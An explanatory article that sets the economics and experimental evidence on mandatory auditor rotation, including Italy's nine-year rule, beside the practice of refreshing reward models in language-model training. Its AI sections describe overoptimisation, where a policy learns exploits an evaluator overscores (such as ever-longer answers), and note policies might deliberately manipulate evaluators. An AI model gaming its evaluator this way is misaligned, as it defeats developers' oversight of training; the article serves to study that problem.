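# Mandatory Auditor Rotation and the Refreshing of Learned Reward Models

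## What auditor rotation and reward-model refreshing are

Mandatory auditor rotation is a legal rule that requires a company to replace the outside accountant who examines its books after a fixed number of years. Italy, South Korea and the European Union have had such rules. Refreshing a reward model means changing the learned scorer that supplies a language model's training signal partway through training. Both practices replace a familiar examiner with a new one in the hope of catching what the old one let through, but they risk losing something the old one had learned.

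### What an audit certifies

A company's managers prepare its financial statements, and shareholders and lenders must decide how much to trust them. An auditor examines the statements and publishes an opinion. Under *International Standard on Auditing 200*, from the International Federation of Accountants (IFAC), the profession's global body, the opinion covers whether the statements follow the applicable accounting rules in all material respects. A misstatement is material if it could plausibly change an economic decision based on the statements. The auditor aims for "reasonable assurance", which is high but not absolute confidence, because most audit evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive. A clean opinion does not guarantee that the company will survive or that its managers run it well.

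A company pays its own auditor. Shareholders or a committee of the board usually make the formal appointment, but Horton, Livne and Pettinicchio (2020) point out in *Empirical Evidence on Audit Quality under a Dual Mandatory Auditor Rotation Rule* that management controls how the company hires and keeps its auditor. They draw on DeAngelo's 1981 argument that a client costs more to audit at first, while the auditor is learning about the company, and less afterwards. The auditor can therefore expect years of profit from a client it keeps, and loses that profit if the client leaves. This gives managers power over the auditor who is supposed to check them.

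Outsiders see little of the audit work itself. They read an opinion in largely standard wording, and a careless audit of honest accounts ends in the same opinion as a careful one. A failure comes to light only if the accounts contained a material misstatement, the auditor missed it or let it pass, and somebody later found out. Outsiders also can't observe whether an auditor is independent, only whether the auditor appears to be. The *Handbook of International Code of Ethics for Professional Accountants* (2025), published by the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA), distinguishes independence of mind, which is a mental state, from independence in appearance, which is what a reasonable and informed third party would conclude from the facts.

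### Fresh eyes against knowledge of the client

Rotation rules come in two forms. Audit-firm rotation limits the firm's tenure, the number of consecutive years it has served the same client. When the firm reaches the limit, the company must hire another one. Partner rotation applies to the individual who leads the audit, and the firm may stay. The difference is large in practice because partner rotation leaves the firm's methods, earlier working papers and most of the team in place.

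The case for rotation starts from the familiarity threat, which IESBA defines as the danger that, after a long or close relationship, an accountant becomes too sympathetic to a client's interests or too accepting of its work. A new auditor has no such history with the client and no earlier judgement to defend. According to Florio (2024), in *A structured literature review of empirical research on mandatory auditor rotation*, supporters tend to prefer changing the whole firm because a partner from a rival firm is freer to contradict the previous auditor than a colleague would be. Supporters also argue that an auditor who must leave anyway has less future income to protect by giving way to management. They add that an auditor who knows a new one will soon review the files has a reason to work harder in the last year, to avoid the embarrassment of leaving errors to be found.

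Opponents of mandatory rotation first object that it loses client-specific knowledge, which is what an auditor has learned about one company's business, systems and accounting habits and cannot use for another client. A new firm has to build up this knowledge again and may miss material errors while it does. Partner rotation loses less of it because the rest of the team keeps it. Opponents also object to the fixed departure date, which supporters count in their favour. An auditor who must leave on a known date has less reason to spend time learning about the client, because most of that knowledge is useless elsewhere. Rotation also takes time and money, since the company has to run a tender and explain its business to new people.

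IESBA's *Long Association Exposure Draft* warns of over-familiarity with a client and its staff, but it also says that accumulated knowledge of the client contributes to audit quality. Both come from the same years of contact, so the dispute is over which matters more at a given tenure, and argument alone cannot settle it.

### Two indirect measures of audit quality

Since nobody outside can observe quality, researchers look for traces of it in the accounts and in share prices.

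The commonest trace in the accounts is abnormal accruals. An accrual is a part of reported profit that does not match cash received or paid in the same year: a sale on credit counts as revenue now although the customer pays later. Accruals leave managers room for judgement, and so room to flatter the result. Abnormal accruals are the portion that cash flows and sales do not explain, and researchers read a larger portion as a sign of a weaker audit. A simple version, which Horton and colleagues use, looks at working capital:

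abnormal working capital accruals = | WC this year − WC last year × (sales this year ÷ sales last year) |

Here WC is current assets without cash and short-term investments, minus current liabilities without short-term debt, all divided by total assets.

An invented company has total assets of €100 million in both years. Its current assets are €60 million, or €47 million without cash and short-term investments. Its current liabilities are €35 million, or €20 million without short-term debt. Its working capital is therefore €27 million. Last year it was €20 million, and sales have since grown by 10%. If working capital had grown at the same rate, it would now be €22 million. The remaining €5 million is abnormal, or 0.05 when divided by total assets. Among the Italian listed companies that Horton and colleagues studied, the median was 0.042 and the mean was 0.101, so this company would look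 slightly worse than a typical one.

That €5 million may have a legitimate explanation. The company may have stocked up before a product launch, or given a big customer longer to pay. It may also have recorded fake sales, but these raise reported sales and therefore predicted working capital, so the measure misses part of the fraud. Taking the absolute value stops overstatements and understatements from cancelling out in an average, but it scores an overly cautious company as badly as one that exaggerates its earnings. The measure also reflects the auditor's work only indirectly, because a company with scrupulous managers will show low abnormal accruals even under a poor auditor. The mean is more than twice the median, so a few extreme companies strongly affect any average.

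More elaborate versions replace the sales adjustment with a regression. One, based on Dechow and Dichev, predicts accruals from operating cash flow in the previous, current and following years, and measures the size of the unexplained remainder. The change in sales and the stock of fixed assets were later added as predictors. Another version compares growth in unpaid customer bills with growth in revenue. These refinements reduce the error, but they still treat whatever the equation fails to predict as abnormal.

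The earnings response coefficient measures how strongly share returns move with reported earnings. Researchers estimate it by regressing companies' yearly share returns on their earnings. With earnings expressed as a percentage of assets, a coefficient of 2 would mean that one extra percentage point of earnings goes with two extra percentage points of return. Researchers use the coefficient because they expect investors to respond more to a profit figure they trust. To study rotation, Horton and colleagues let the coefficient differ in years when the audit partner or firm changed. Because it measures what investors believe, the coefficient could rise after a rotation that made the auditor look more independent but didn't change the audit.

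### How a reward model comes to guide training

A developer who wants a language model to give helpful answers has no formula for helpfulness and cannot pay people to read every answer produced in training. The usual substitute is a reward model, a second language model that scores each answer with a single number instead of writing text. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) describes the steps. The developer first fine-tunes a language model on example answers. That model writes two answers to each of many prompts, and an annotator marks the better one. The reward model then learns to predict the annotators' choices.

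Its scores connect to those choices through a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If the reward model gives answers A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), the probability that an annotator prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a one-point lead gives 0.73, and a two-point lead gives 0.88. Training adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. Some papers, such as *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), also divide the score difference by a constant called a noise scale. The larger the constant, the closer every choice comes to a coin toss.

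The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Adding ten to every score would change no prediction, so the zero point is arbitrary, and two reward models that rank every answer identically can still give the same good answer different scores. This is one reason why calibration, meaning how well an evaluator's scores match true quality, does not automatically carry over to the next reward model, and neither do the thresholds and settings that a developer has tuned to those scores. The labels are also noisy. Coste and colleagues cite agreement among human annotators of 60 to 75%, and their own reward models predicted held-out choices with about the same accuracy.

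An LLM judge does a similar job to a reward model. It is a language model that the developer instructs or trains to grade an answer or pick the better of two. From here on, "evaluator" means either a reward model or an LLM judge.

The policy is the model in training. It writes an answer, the evaluator scores it, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers commonly subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

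training reward = r(answer) − λ × log(probability now ÷ probability at the start)

If the policy is now ten times as likely to give an answer as it was at the start, that answer incurs a penalty of λ log 10, or about 2.3λ. The average of the log of this likelihood ratio over the policy's own answers is the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved, and λ sets how heavily that movement is penalized. Another method, best-of-n sampling, doesn't train the policy. The model writes n answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. The KL divergence of this method is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 6 for a thousand answers.

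### The overoptimisation curve of 2022

By 2022 researchers had often seen a policy's scores climb while its answers got worse, but few had measured the effect because it takes a great many human labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) of OpenAI replaced the human annotators with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model, whose scores counted as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of them to train smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against each smaller model, with reinforcement learning and with best-of-n, and tracked the gold score. The main reinforcement-learning runs had no KL penalty.

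The small model's score went on rising. The gold score rose, flattened and then fell, and that falling stretch is overoptimisation. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the gain in gold score:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α reflects how quickly optimisation improves the answers at first, and β how quickly the evaluator's errors reduce that gain. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α/2β and falls to zero at d = α/β. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best stopping point would be a KL divergence of 6.25, and at 25 the answers would be no better than at the start. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still held when they later extended the experiment to n = 60,000.

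They attribute the curve to two kinds of error. Some error is random, so the top-scoring answer ranks first partly because of luck. This slows the gain, but under simple assumptions about the noise it cannot make the gold score fall. In their account, the fall comes from answers unlike anything in the reward model's training data. Suppose longer answers were always better in that data. The reward model learns that length is good, the policy writes longer and longer answers, and eventually the extra words stop helping but the reward model's score keeps rising. An exploit is a kind of output that an evaluator scores too highly in this way and that training therefore reinforces.

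Larger reward models and more comparisons both reduced the decline. In Gao and colleagues' runs, the KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training early and did not improve the gold score at a given KL distance, though they warned that this could depend on their settings. Coste and colleagues later found that a KL penalty could remove overoptimisation against a single reward model, but only at a weight that substantially reduced performance.

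These results come from models of the GPT-3 generation, with a model used in place of human judgement. Gao and colleagues cautioned that the laws might break down once policies could deliberately manipulate their evaluators. Later work has extended the result without repeating it exactly. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues studied methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. They used GPT-4 to judge quality and found that the reinforcement-learning formula still fitted well.

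Aouad and colleagues accounted for the amount of preference data, which the 2022 formulas had left vague. They trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and used a gold evaluator with 70 billion parameters. The best attainable gold score grew very slowly, roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Under that law, doubling the part of the gain that depends on data requires raising the number of comparisons to its fourth power. For the smallest reward model, a plain logarithm fitted almost equally well, so the slow growth is better established than the exact formula. They collected all their comparisons in advance, and they reweighted or selected finished answers rather than training a policy.

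### Three ways to refresh an evaluator

Gao, Coste, Aouad and their colleagues all kept the evaluator fixed while they optimised against it. A refresh is any change of evaluator during training. Developers can make one in three ways. They can retrain in rounds, each time pausing to gather new labels on the policy's current answers and train a new reward model with them before resuming. They can update the evaluator continuously as the policy learns. Or they can swap in a different evaluator, perhaps one with another base model or other training data.

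None of these is sure to help. Some exploits may also work on the successor, and the share that do is called the carry-over. Settings that suited the old evaluator can also be wrong for the new one. For instance, if the new evaluator's scores are spread twice as widely, the same λ restrains the policy half as much.

The first question is when refreshing a reward model limits overoptimisation and when it only discards calibration that the developer will have to rebuild. Auditors have faced a similar choice for decades. The second question is how much of the evidence about them applies to a reward model, which has no fees or reputation to protect.

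## Economic models and laboratory experiments on auditor rotation

An audit exposes a misstatement only if the auditor discovers it and then reports it. In 1981 the accounting researcher Linda DeAngelo defined audit quality as the market's estimate of the probability that both happen. Van Elten (2018), in *Essays on Experimental Audit Research*, sorts the arguments about rotation by these two steps and suggests that rotation makes auditors more willing to report misstatements but worse at discovering them. The share of misstatements exposed is the product of the two rates, so rotation could raise or lower it. If an auditor discovers 80% of misstatements and reports half of those, the audit exposes 40%. If rotation cut discovery to 60% and raised reporting to 70%, the audit would expose 42%. If reporting rose only to 60%, it would expose 36%.

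### Future fees and the first-year discount

DeAngelo (1981) developed the argument about reporting in *Auditor independence, 'low balling', and disclosure regulation*, and Simunic and Stein (1986) set out her reasoning in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*. When a company looks for a new auditor, the competing firms know that the later years will be cheaper to audit and therefore profitable, so they give up that profit in advance to win the contract. This pushes the first-year fee below the first-year cost, which is called lowballing. In later years the fee exceeds the cost of continuing the audit, and economists call this surplus a quasi-rent because it repays an earlier investment.

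Suppose, with invented figures and no interest, that an audit costs €140,000 in the first year and €100,000 in each later year. The auditor can charge €105,000 in the later years, because the client would rather pay that than run a tender and explain its business to a new auditor. The auditor therefore earns a quasi-rent of €5,000 in each later year. An auditor who expects to stay ten years will earn €45,000 in quasi-rents, so competition pushes its first-year bid down to €95,000. With a legal limit of four years, the quasi-rents total only €15,000, and the bid falls only to €125,000.

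The auditor would also lose these sums if the client dismissed it after the first year. The four-year limit cuts this potential loss from €45,000 to €15,000, and in the final year it is zero.

The result depends on later fees staying the same. Van Elten reports a counterargument that auditors would charge more under rotation to recover their start-up costs sooner. If the later fee in the example rose to €115,000, three years would bring in the same €45,000 as nine years did before. The auditor would have as much to lose at the start, but that amount would fall to zero sooner.

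DeAngelo also argued that quasi-rents can keep an auditor honest. An auditor caught helping one client mislead investors may lose its other clients, so their future fees act as what Simunic and Stein call a "collateral bond". In the ten-year example, a firm with 100 other clients spread evenly across the years of tenure has €2.25 million of quasi-rents still to come from them. If exposure would cost the firm all of this, giving in to a client worth €45,000 to keep its business pays only when the chance of exposure is below 2%. For a firm with four other clients, the threshold is 50%. DeAngelo therefore expected large audit firms to be more independent.

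A limit on tenure reduces this bond too. With a four-year limit, the 100 other clients are worth €750,000 and the newest client is worth €15,000, so the threshold is still 2% because the temptation and the deterrent have shrunk in the same proportion. The gain comes in a client's final year, when the temptation from that client has gone but the bond from the others remains. A four-year limit makes final years more frequent. The deterrent is central to the theory Arruñada (2000) sets out in *Audit Quality*, which treats quasi-rents as a private guarantee of quality that works best when an auditor's fee income comes from many clients.

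Simunic and Stein doubted the argument's foundations because nobody had shown by 1986 that auditing has a significant learning curve, which the argument requires. They also found the connection between the bond and the probability of discovering a misstatement very vague. Fear of losing clients gives an auditor a reason to report the misstatements it finds, but it is less clear how that fear would help it find them.

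### Knowledge that expires and a successor who checks

A fixed departure date also gives an auditor less incentive to learn about a client. Suppose an auditor could spend €12,000 in its first year on understanding how a client values its stock, and would save €3,000 of work in every later year. Over nine more years it would save €27,000, more than it spent. Over three more years it would save only €9,000, so a profit-maximising auditor wouldn't spend the money. An auditor in the seventh year of a ten-year term also has only three years left to recover the expense. Van Elten adds that a firm may send its most experienced people to clients it can keep. Higher fees could again offset the effect, if clients agreed to pay them.

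The fear of leaving errors for a successor to find has the opposite effect. Lennox, Wu and Zhang, whom Horton and colleagues quote, called this the embarrassment effect in 2014. According to SMU, a university in Singapore, an incoming partner who is unhappy with last year's work may tell others in the firm and damage the departing partner's reputation there. Both effects can operate at once, so a departing auditor might check this year's figures more carefully and still see no point in learning a new part of the business.

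In a 2006 study that Van Elten reviews in detail, Arel, Brody and Pany tested the embarrassment effect with a written case. Practising accountants read about a client that refused to correct a material item, and rated how likely they were to qualify their audit opinion, that is, to state a reservation in it. Some of them also read that their firm had to leave after this audit and that a successor would review the work. These accountants were more likely to qualify the opinion. But they had also read in the instructions that how they resolved the issue would be obvious to the successor, which comes close to giving them the right answer. The client and the successor were also hypothetical.

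Amanda Winn of the University of Kansas found the reverse. The experienced auditors in her study reduced their effort before a partner rotation, according to *Audit effort affected by partner rotation and board inspections, study finds* (Niccum, 2021). So the evidence conflicts on the direction of the effect, even without considering field data on real partner changes.

### What formal models add

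A client's managers react to the auditor they expect to face. Formal models are meant to capture this reaction, which the arguments so far have left out.

Lu and Sivaramakrishnan (2009), in *Mandatory audit firm rotation*, model a market in which some auditors lean towards conservative reports and others towards aggressive ones. Companies can go opinion shopping, which means hiring an auditor whose bias suits them. The measure of a rotation rule is how well companies then invest their money. When companies shop for opinions, requiring every company to rotate auditors improves investment at some and worsens it at others.

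*The Effects of Auditor Tenure on Fraud and Its Detection* (Patterson, Smith and Tiras) compares a company that changes its auditor after one year with one that keeps the same auditor for two. The manager is dishonest with probability θ. A dishonest manager chooses amounts of fraud a₁ and a₂ in the first and second years, and the auditor chooses effort levels x₁ and x₂. Fraud escapes detection in a given year with probability e^(−x), so each extra unit of effort reduces that probability by less than the one before. The manager gains R per unit of undetected fraud and incurs a penalty of (p/2)a² if caught. The auditor pays k per unit of effort and L per unit of fraud it misses. If the auditor catches the manager in the first year, the game ends. Otherwise, the second-year auditor takes the clean result as some evidence of honesty and lowers its estimate of θ.

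In either year, the manager's best choice is

a = (R/p) × e^(−x) / (1 − e^(−x))

More audit effort therefore deters fraud as well as detecting it. An auditor who will leave after the first year adds effort until the last unit costs as much as the liability it saves:

θe^(−x₁) × a₁L₁ = k₁

An auditor who will stay has more to gain from early effort. Setting the derivative of its two-year payoff to zero gives

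θe^(−x₁) × (a₁L₁ + a₂L₂e^(−x₂) + k₂x₂) = k₁

The added terms are next year's expected liability and the cost of next year's audit work. Catching a dishonest manager now avoids both.

The table shows the solutions to these equations for invented values: θ = 0.2, L = 10, and R, p and k equal to 1 in both years.

| | New auditor in year two | Same auditor in both years |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catching a dishonest manager in year one | 50% | 77% |
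| Chance of catching one in year two, if missed in year one | 40% | 28% |
| Amount of fraud attempted in year one | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| Amount of fraud attempted in year two | 1.50 | 2.55 |
| Chance that a dishonest manager escapes in both years | 30% | 17% |
| Expected undetected fraud over both years | 0.19 | 0.10 |

The example follows the general pattern that Patterson and colleagues derive. In their model, keeping the auditor lowers total undetected fraud, but the continuing auditor makes less effort in the second year than a new one would because it has done more of the work earlier. A regulator who saw only the second year might wrongly conclude that the auditor had grown too close to the client.

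This model leaves out the usual arguments for and against rotation. Auditors never become less independent, so a newcomer's fresh look has nothing to correct. The newcomer also has all the important knowledge, because it can work out exactly how much effort its predecessor made. The continuing auditor's only advantage is that it can plan two years together. Patterson and colleagues offer the result as a baseline for field studies. Many of those studies find better accounts under longer tenure and infer that independence has survived. A continuing auditor should do better anyway, so the proper test is whether the improvement is as large as the model implies.

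Rotation looks more useful if auditors hide their past mistakes. In a 2010 model by Corona and Randhawa, an auditor who missed a fraud one year may keep quiet on finding it later, because reporting it would reveal the earlier failure, while a new auditor has no such failure to hide. Patterson and colleagues object that this model contains no penalty for hiding fraud, so it can't show the benefits of keeping an auditor. Their own model leaves out the reputation an auditor could lose by uncovering a fraud it had missed. The two models give different results on rotation largely because they make different assumptions about how much an auditor loses by admitting an old mistake.

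### Experiments on pressure from the client

Company records are a poor guide to how auditor tenure affects audit quality. Bowlin, Hobson and Piercey point out in *Surprising Effects of Mandatory Auditor Rotation on Audit Quality* that auditors tend to drop their more aggressive clients, and aggressive companies tend to go through more auditors. Companies that keep their auditors longer would therefore have better accounts even if tenure itself had no effect. In a laboratory, researchers can assign people to rotation at random and record lies and low effort that never appear in a database.

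Dopuch, King and Schwartz (2001), in *An Experimental Investigation of Retention and Rotation Requirements*, tested the argument about future fees. According to Van Elten, students played 25 rounds as managers and auditors. In each round the auditor learned privately whether the manager's investment was highly profitable, then issued a report. Managers gained from a report of high profits, and auditors who gave one kept their jobs automatically. A manager could dismiss an auditor who reported low profits, and a dismissed auditor earned nothing for at least one round. The experimenters fined auditors who misreported what they had learned.

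Dopuch and colleagues ran this game under four sets of rules: no requirement, compulsory retention of the auditor, compulsory rotation, and both. With rotation, an auditor moved to another manager after at most four rounds. Auditors were less willing to bias their reports towards management under the two sets of rules that included rotation, as DeAngelo's argument implies.

The design isolates the financial motive well but leaves out discovery. The auditor knew the truth in every round, so rotation could not destroy useful knowledge. Van Elten notes as another limit that the reports went only to the manager. No investor relied on them, and an honest report may have reflected a wish to avoid the fine more than independence of mind.

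Wang and Tuttle's 2009 experiment added negotiation between auditor and client. Pairs of students bargained by typed messages over the value of an asset, and the client gained from a high figure. A pair could stay together for up to 20 rounds without rotation, but for only three with it. If they failed to agree, the auditor risked a round without pay, because there was always one more auditor than clients. Auditors facing rotation cooperated less with their clients. Van Elten doubts that the threat of unemployment was strong, since almost nobody stayed out of work for more than one round. The experiment also had no standard for a correct outcome, so a tough auditor may have been independent or merely afraid of losing money.

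In a 2008 experiment by Hatfield, Agoglia and Sanchez, professional auditors reviewed eight discrepancies in a client's accounts, four of them material, and chose which to raise with a computer-simulated manager. Auditors who had read that the client was inviting bids for next year's audit raised fewer. The result shows that the prospect of losing a client can change what auditors raise, although losing a tender differs from having to leave under mandatory rotation.

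Rotation might also make auditors look more independent to investors. *Auditor rotation and the appearance of independence* compared non-professional investors' reactions to five-year rotation of the audit firm and five-year rotation of the partner. Its first experiment found no statistically significant difference in how independent investors thought the auditor was, or in how much of a disputed correction they expected management to record. Investors expected more independence when the company had a strong audit committee, the part of the board that oversees the audit. The comparison had no group without rotation, so it cannot show whether either rule reassured investors.

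### When rotation weakens scepticism

In *The Effects of Auditor Rotation, Professional Skepticism, and Interactions with Managers*, Bowlin, Hobson and Piercey (2015) removed the financial pressure and looked at how auditors form judgements. They used support theory, a psychological account in which people judge a claim by how much evidence for it they can call to mind. An auditor who asks how honest a manager is will look for signs of honesty. These are easy to find if the auditor knows the manager well, so the auditor becomes too trusting. An auditor who asks how dishonest the manager is will look for grounds for suspicion, and familiarity makes those easier to find too. Rotation takes away the supporting evidence in both cases, so it should make a trusting auditor more careful and a sceptical auditor less careful.

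The experiment involved 226 college students and lasted 90 minutes, according to Accounting & Compliance Alert's *Academic Report Questions Benefits of Auditor Term Limits* (2015). Half kept the same partner for 20 rounds and the rest changed partners. In each round, the manager chose conservative or aggressive reporting and told the auditor, truthfully or not, which it was. The auditor rated the manager's honesty or dishonesty, depending on the assigned frame, then chose a cheap or a costly audit. The auditor did better with a cheap audit if the report was conservative and a costly one if it was aggressive. The manager did better with aggressive reporting if the audit was cheap and conservative reporting if it was costly. If either player settled on one option, the other could therefore take advantage.

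Posner (2015) relays the main percentages:

| | Trusting frame, same partner | Trusting frame, rotation | Sceptical frame, same partner | Sceptical frame, rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-effort audits | 64% | 53% | 54% | 64% |
| Aggressive reporting met by a low-effort audit | 33% | 23% | 25% | 38% |

Rotation helped trusting auditors about as much as it harmed sceptical ones, so with the groups weighted equally, the average share of low-effort audits was 59% without rotation and 58.5% with it. An experiment that ignored the frame would have found almost no effect. Sceptical auditors without rotation did nearly as well as trusting auditors with it. Bowlin and colleagues conclude that training auditors to ask about dishonesty may be cheaper than replacing them. The finding weakens the case for rotation where auditing standards already encourage auditors to ask that question.

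It is less certain how far the result applies in practice. The participants were students, and the instructions described their roles in neutral terms without mentioning auditing. Auditors in the rotation group met a new manager every round, equivalent to a one-year limit on tenure, which is far shorter than any limit under discussion in Europe. Managers could not dismiss auditors, so the experiment could not test the effect of rotation that Dopuch and colleagues found. The only knowledge auditors could lose through rotation was of a manager's past behaviour in a simple game, not of a company's systems. Bowlin, Hobson and Piercey (2024) published a one-page correction under the same title, but the percentages come from 2015 press coverage and reflect the original version.

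Van Elten's own experiment, with 240 students in 16 sessions, also found a benefit in a long relationship between auditor and manager. An investor put in money, which was multiplied by a random amount, and a manager proposed how much to return. The auditor received a signal about the multiplier and could send the manager a message before deciding whether to approve the final offer. Auditors who stayed with the same manager formed a closer relationship, served investors better and were more willing to reject a bad offer. The benefit disappeared when the auditor had too little power over the manager. Familiarity did not make these auditors more lenient, but the players were strangers who spent one session together, and years of working with the same finance director may have a different effect.

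### Fresh eyes and lost knowledge among professionals

Case studies with practising auditors come closer to the question of discovery. In a 1995 experiment by Tan, some auditors assessed a client's financial health, then reassessed it using new facts from a year later in the story. Others made only the second assessment, after reading a predecessor's first one. When Tan later asked them what they remembered, those who had made the first assessment themselves concentrated more on facts that agreed with it. Hatfield, Jackson and Vandervelde found a similar attachment to earlier judgements in 2011. Their auditors dealt with an error that had been too small to matter the year before but had since become material. Those who had let it pass themselves proposed smaller corrections than those who had inherited the decision.

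In 2007, Joe and Vandervelde measured the client knowledge lost when auditors change. One group of auditors did a preliminary task that taught them about a client's business, while another group read the working papers of an auditor who had done it. Both groups then looked for weak controls, possible fraud and other risks. The auditors who had done the preliminary task brought more knowledge to the audit. Reading a predecessor's papers is close to what an incoming firm does, so the result supports the claim that working papers don't transfer everything an auditor learns.

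These experiments used different tasks and measures, so subtracting the loss in one from the gain in another would not give the best length of tenure. They probably also understate the loss, because Joe and Vandervelde's participants learned about their client from a single exercise, whereas a departing audit firm may take with it what its staff learned over nine annual audits.

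## Italy: audit-firm rotation since 1975

Italian listed companies have had to change their audit firm at fixed intervals for decades. Researchers there can therefore study professional auditors who have real clients and fees and know when they must leave, whereas no laboratory experiment can reproduce nine years of annual audits.

### The nine-year limit

Italian law first provided for auditing in 1939, as a voluntary service, according to *Audit firms, audit partners and their impact on audit job* (Tempo, 2017). A presidential decree of 1975 made audits compulsory for listed companies and limited the audit firm's tenure. A company appointed its auditor for three years and could renew the appointment twice. After nine years it had to hire another firm, and it could not return to the old one for five years. The largest listed companies had to comply first, and the rule took effect for the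 rest only in the mid-1980s.

Legislators have changed the details several times since:

| Year of law | Length of one appointment | Renewals allowed | Maximum tenure | Wait before rehiring the same firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 3 years | 2 | 9 years | 5 years |
| 1998 | 3 years | 2 | 9 years | 3 years |
| 2005 | 6 years | 1 | 12 years | 3 years |
| 2006 | 9 years | 0 | 9 years | 3 years |

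The 2005 law, which followed the 2003 bankruptcy of the food group Parmalat, also introduced partner rotation after six years. In Tempo's account, the scandal had shown that changing the firm may achieve little if the partner doesn't change. The twelve-year limit lasted about a year, but partner rotation stayed. *Auditor Changes and Audit Fees in Italy* (McKeon, 2019) reports that Italy also kept the nine-year limit when it adopted the European Union's audit reform in 2016. Of 100 large and medium-sized listed companies, 11 changed auditor between 2016 and 2017, seven of them replacing a firm that had served nine years.

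Before 2006, a company could not drop its auditor in the middle of a three-year term, but it could decline to renew. Most companies kept the same firm for the full nine years anyway.

### Fees, hours and the first three years

The most detailed evidence on costs comes from *Are there adverse consequences of mandatory auditor rotation?* (Cameran, Francis, Marra and Pettinicchio, 2015). They examined three fears about rotation: departing auditors might do less work, clients might pay more, and incoming auditors might know too little to do a good audit. Zanella sets out these fears in *The Dark Side of the Audit Firm Rotation Rule*, a summary from Bocconi University in Milan. The study used proprietary data on fees and working hours at Italian listed companies audited by the Big 4, the four largest international accounting firms. It compared the first and last years of an audit firm's tenure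 with what was normal for a continuing engagement.

Incoming auditors charged 16% less than normal in their first year, although they worked 17% more hours. If an audit normally cost €100,000 and took 1,000 hours, the first-year fee would be €84,000 for 1,170 hours, so the auditor's income per hour would fall from €100 to about €72. In their last year, auditors charged 7% more than normal.

Cameran and colleagues found that later fees more than cancelled the discount. In the example, the extra €7,000 in the last year offsets almost half of the €16,000 discount, and fees averaging 1.3% above normal in the seven years in between would offset the rest. The theory of lowballing predicts this pattern of a loss in the first year and a surplus later. McKeon's smaller and more recent sample fits the first half of the pattern, since audit fees fell at seven of the 11 companies that changed auditor.

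These figures show what happens to fees around a change of auditor in Italy, but not the full cost of the rule. Every company in the study had to rotate, so there was no group that could keep its auditor indefinitely. Companies without a rotation rule also change auditors now and then, and may get a discount from the new auditor too. To find out how much more Italian companies pay because of the rule, researchers would need to know what those companies would have paid without it.

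Cameran and colleagues found no drop in effort or quality in the auditor's last year, which goes against the prediction that auditors with a fixed departure date will reduce their effort as it approaches. They suggest that the 7% premium may be opportunistic, since an auditor who must leave anyway cannot lose the client by overcharging. Horton and colleagues, however, describe the same study as evidence of both greater effort and higher fees before rotation. If so, part of the premium paid for additional work.

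The new auditors' extra hours did not make up for their inexperience with the client. Earnings quality was lower in the three years after a rotation than in the following six. Cameran and colleagues concluded that the Italian evidence does not support mandatory rotation, because companies pay more without getting better audits. They also warned that the costs could be greater in the United States, where clients are larger and a rotation rule might change how accounting firms organise themselves.

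Disciplinary records support the same conclusion, and they come from a regulator that looked at the audit work itself. An earlier Bocconi study found that the stock-market regulator, Consob, was more likely to caution an audit firm in its first year with a client than in any other year, according to Accountancy Age's *Study backs fears over auditor rotation*. Consob can also suspend individual partners it suspects of not applying auditing standards properly. Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta (2016), in *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Audit Quality*, cite a count in which 58% of these measures concerned auditors in their first three years with a client. Only 39% of the company-years in their own sample fell in those years. If the whole market had the same mix, the rate of sanctions was about twice as high in the first three years as in the later six. But Consob sanctioned few partners, and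 the mix in the whole market may have been different.

Horton and colleagues point out that the 2015 study found no significant change in quality in the year of rotation itself, when the incoming firm knows least. This result fits less well with the idea that new auditors struggle. However, a one-year test has far fewer observations than a three-year test, so it could easily miss a real difference. The additional hours in the first year may also have made up for some of the missing knowledge, in which case quality might fall only once the hours return to normal.

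### More cautious accounts in the third term

Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta expected audits to be best at the end of the auditor's tenure, in years seven to nine, when the client can no longer renew the appointment and a successor will soon review the files.

The initial sample was 1,903 yearly observations of non-financial companies listed in Milan between 1985 and 2004. Removing cases with missing data, companies that had changed auditor voluntarily and clients of smaller audit firms left 1,184 observations of 171 companies. The sample ends in 2004 because Italian listed companies then moved to international accounting standards, which would have distorted the comparison.

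Cameran and colleagues used abnormal working capital accruals as their main measure. Unlike Horton and colleagues, they divided by sales instead of total assets and kept the plus or minus sign. A positive figure means that accruals raised profit by more than sales growth would explain, and a negative one means that they lowered it. Cameran and colleagues treated lower figures as more conservative accounting, which they took as a sign of a better audit.

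They then ran a regression that compared each company with itself over time and allowed for its size, debt, growth, profitability, cash flow and recent stock-market listing, among other things. Two further tests used share prices. One followed a method that Basu published in 1997, which treats a company as conservative if its earnings reflect bad news quickly. Here a share return below the market's counts as bad news, and the test measures how far earnings fall with it. The other test estimated the earnings response coefficient. The working-paper version reports the coefficients behind this table, and the last two rows come from adding them up:

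| | Years 1–3 | Years 4–6 | Years 7–9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average abnormal accruals, as a share of sales | 1.1% | 0.3% | −0.5% |
| Difference from years 1–3 in the regression | | −0.4 points | −1.2 points |
| Fall in earnings per 10-point shortfall in share return, as a share of the share price | 0.3% | 0.8% | 2.2% |
| Earnings response coefficient | 1.18 | 1.02 | 2.76 |

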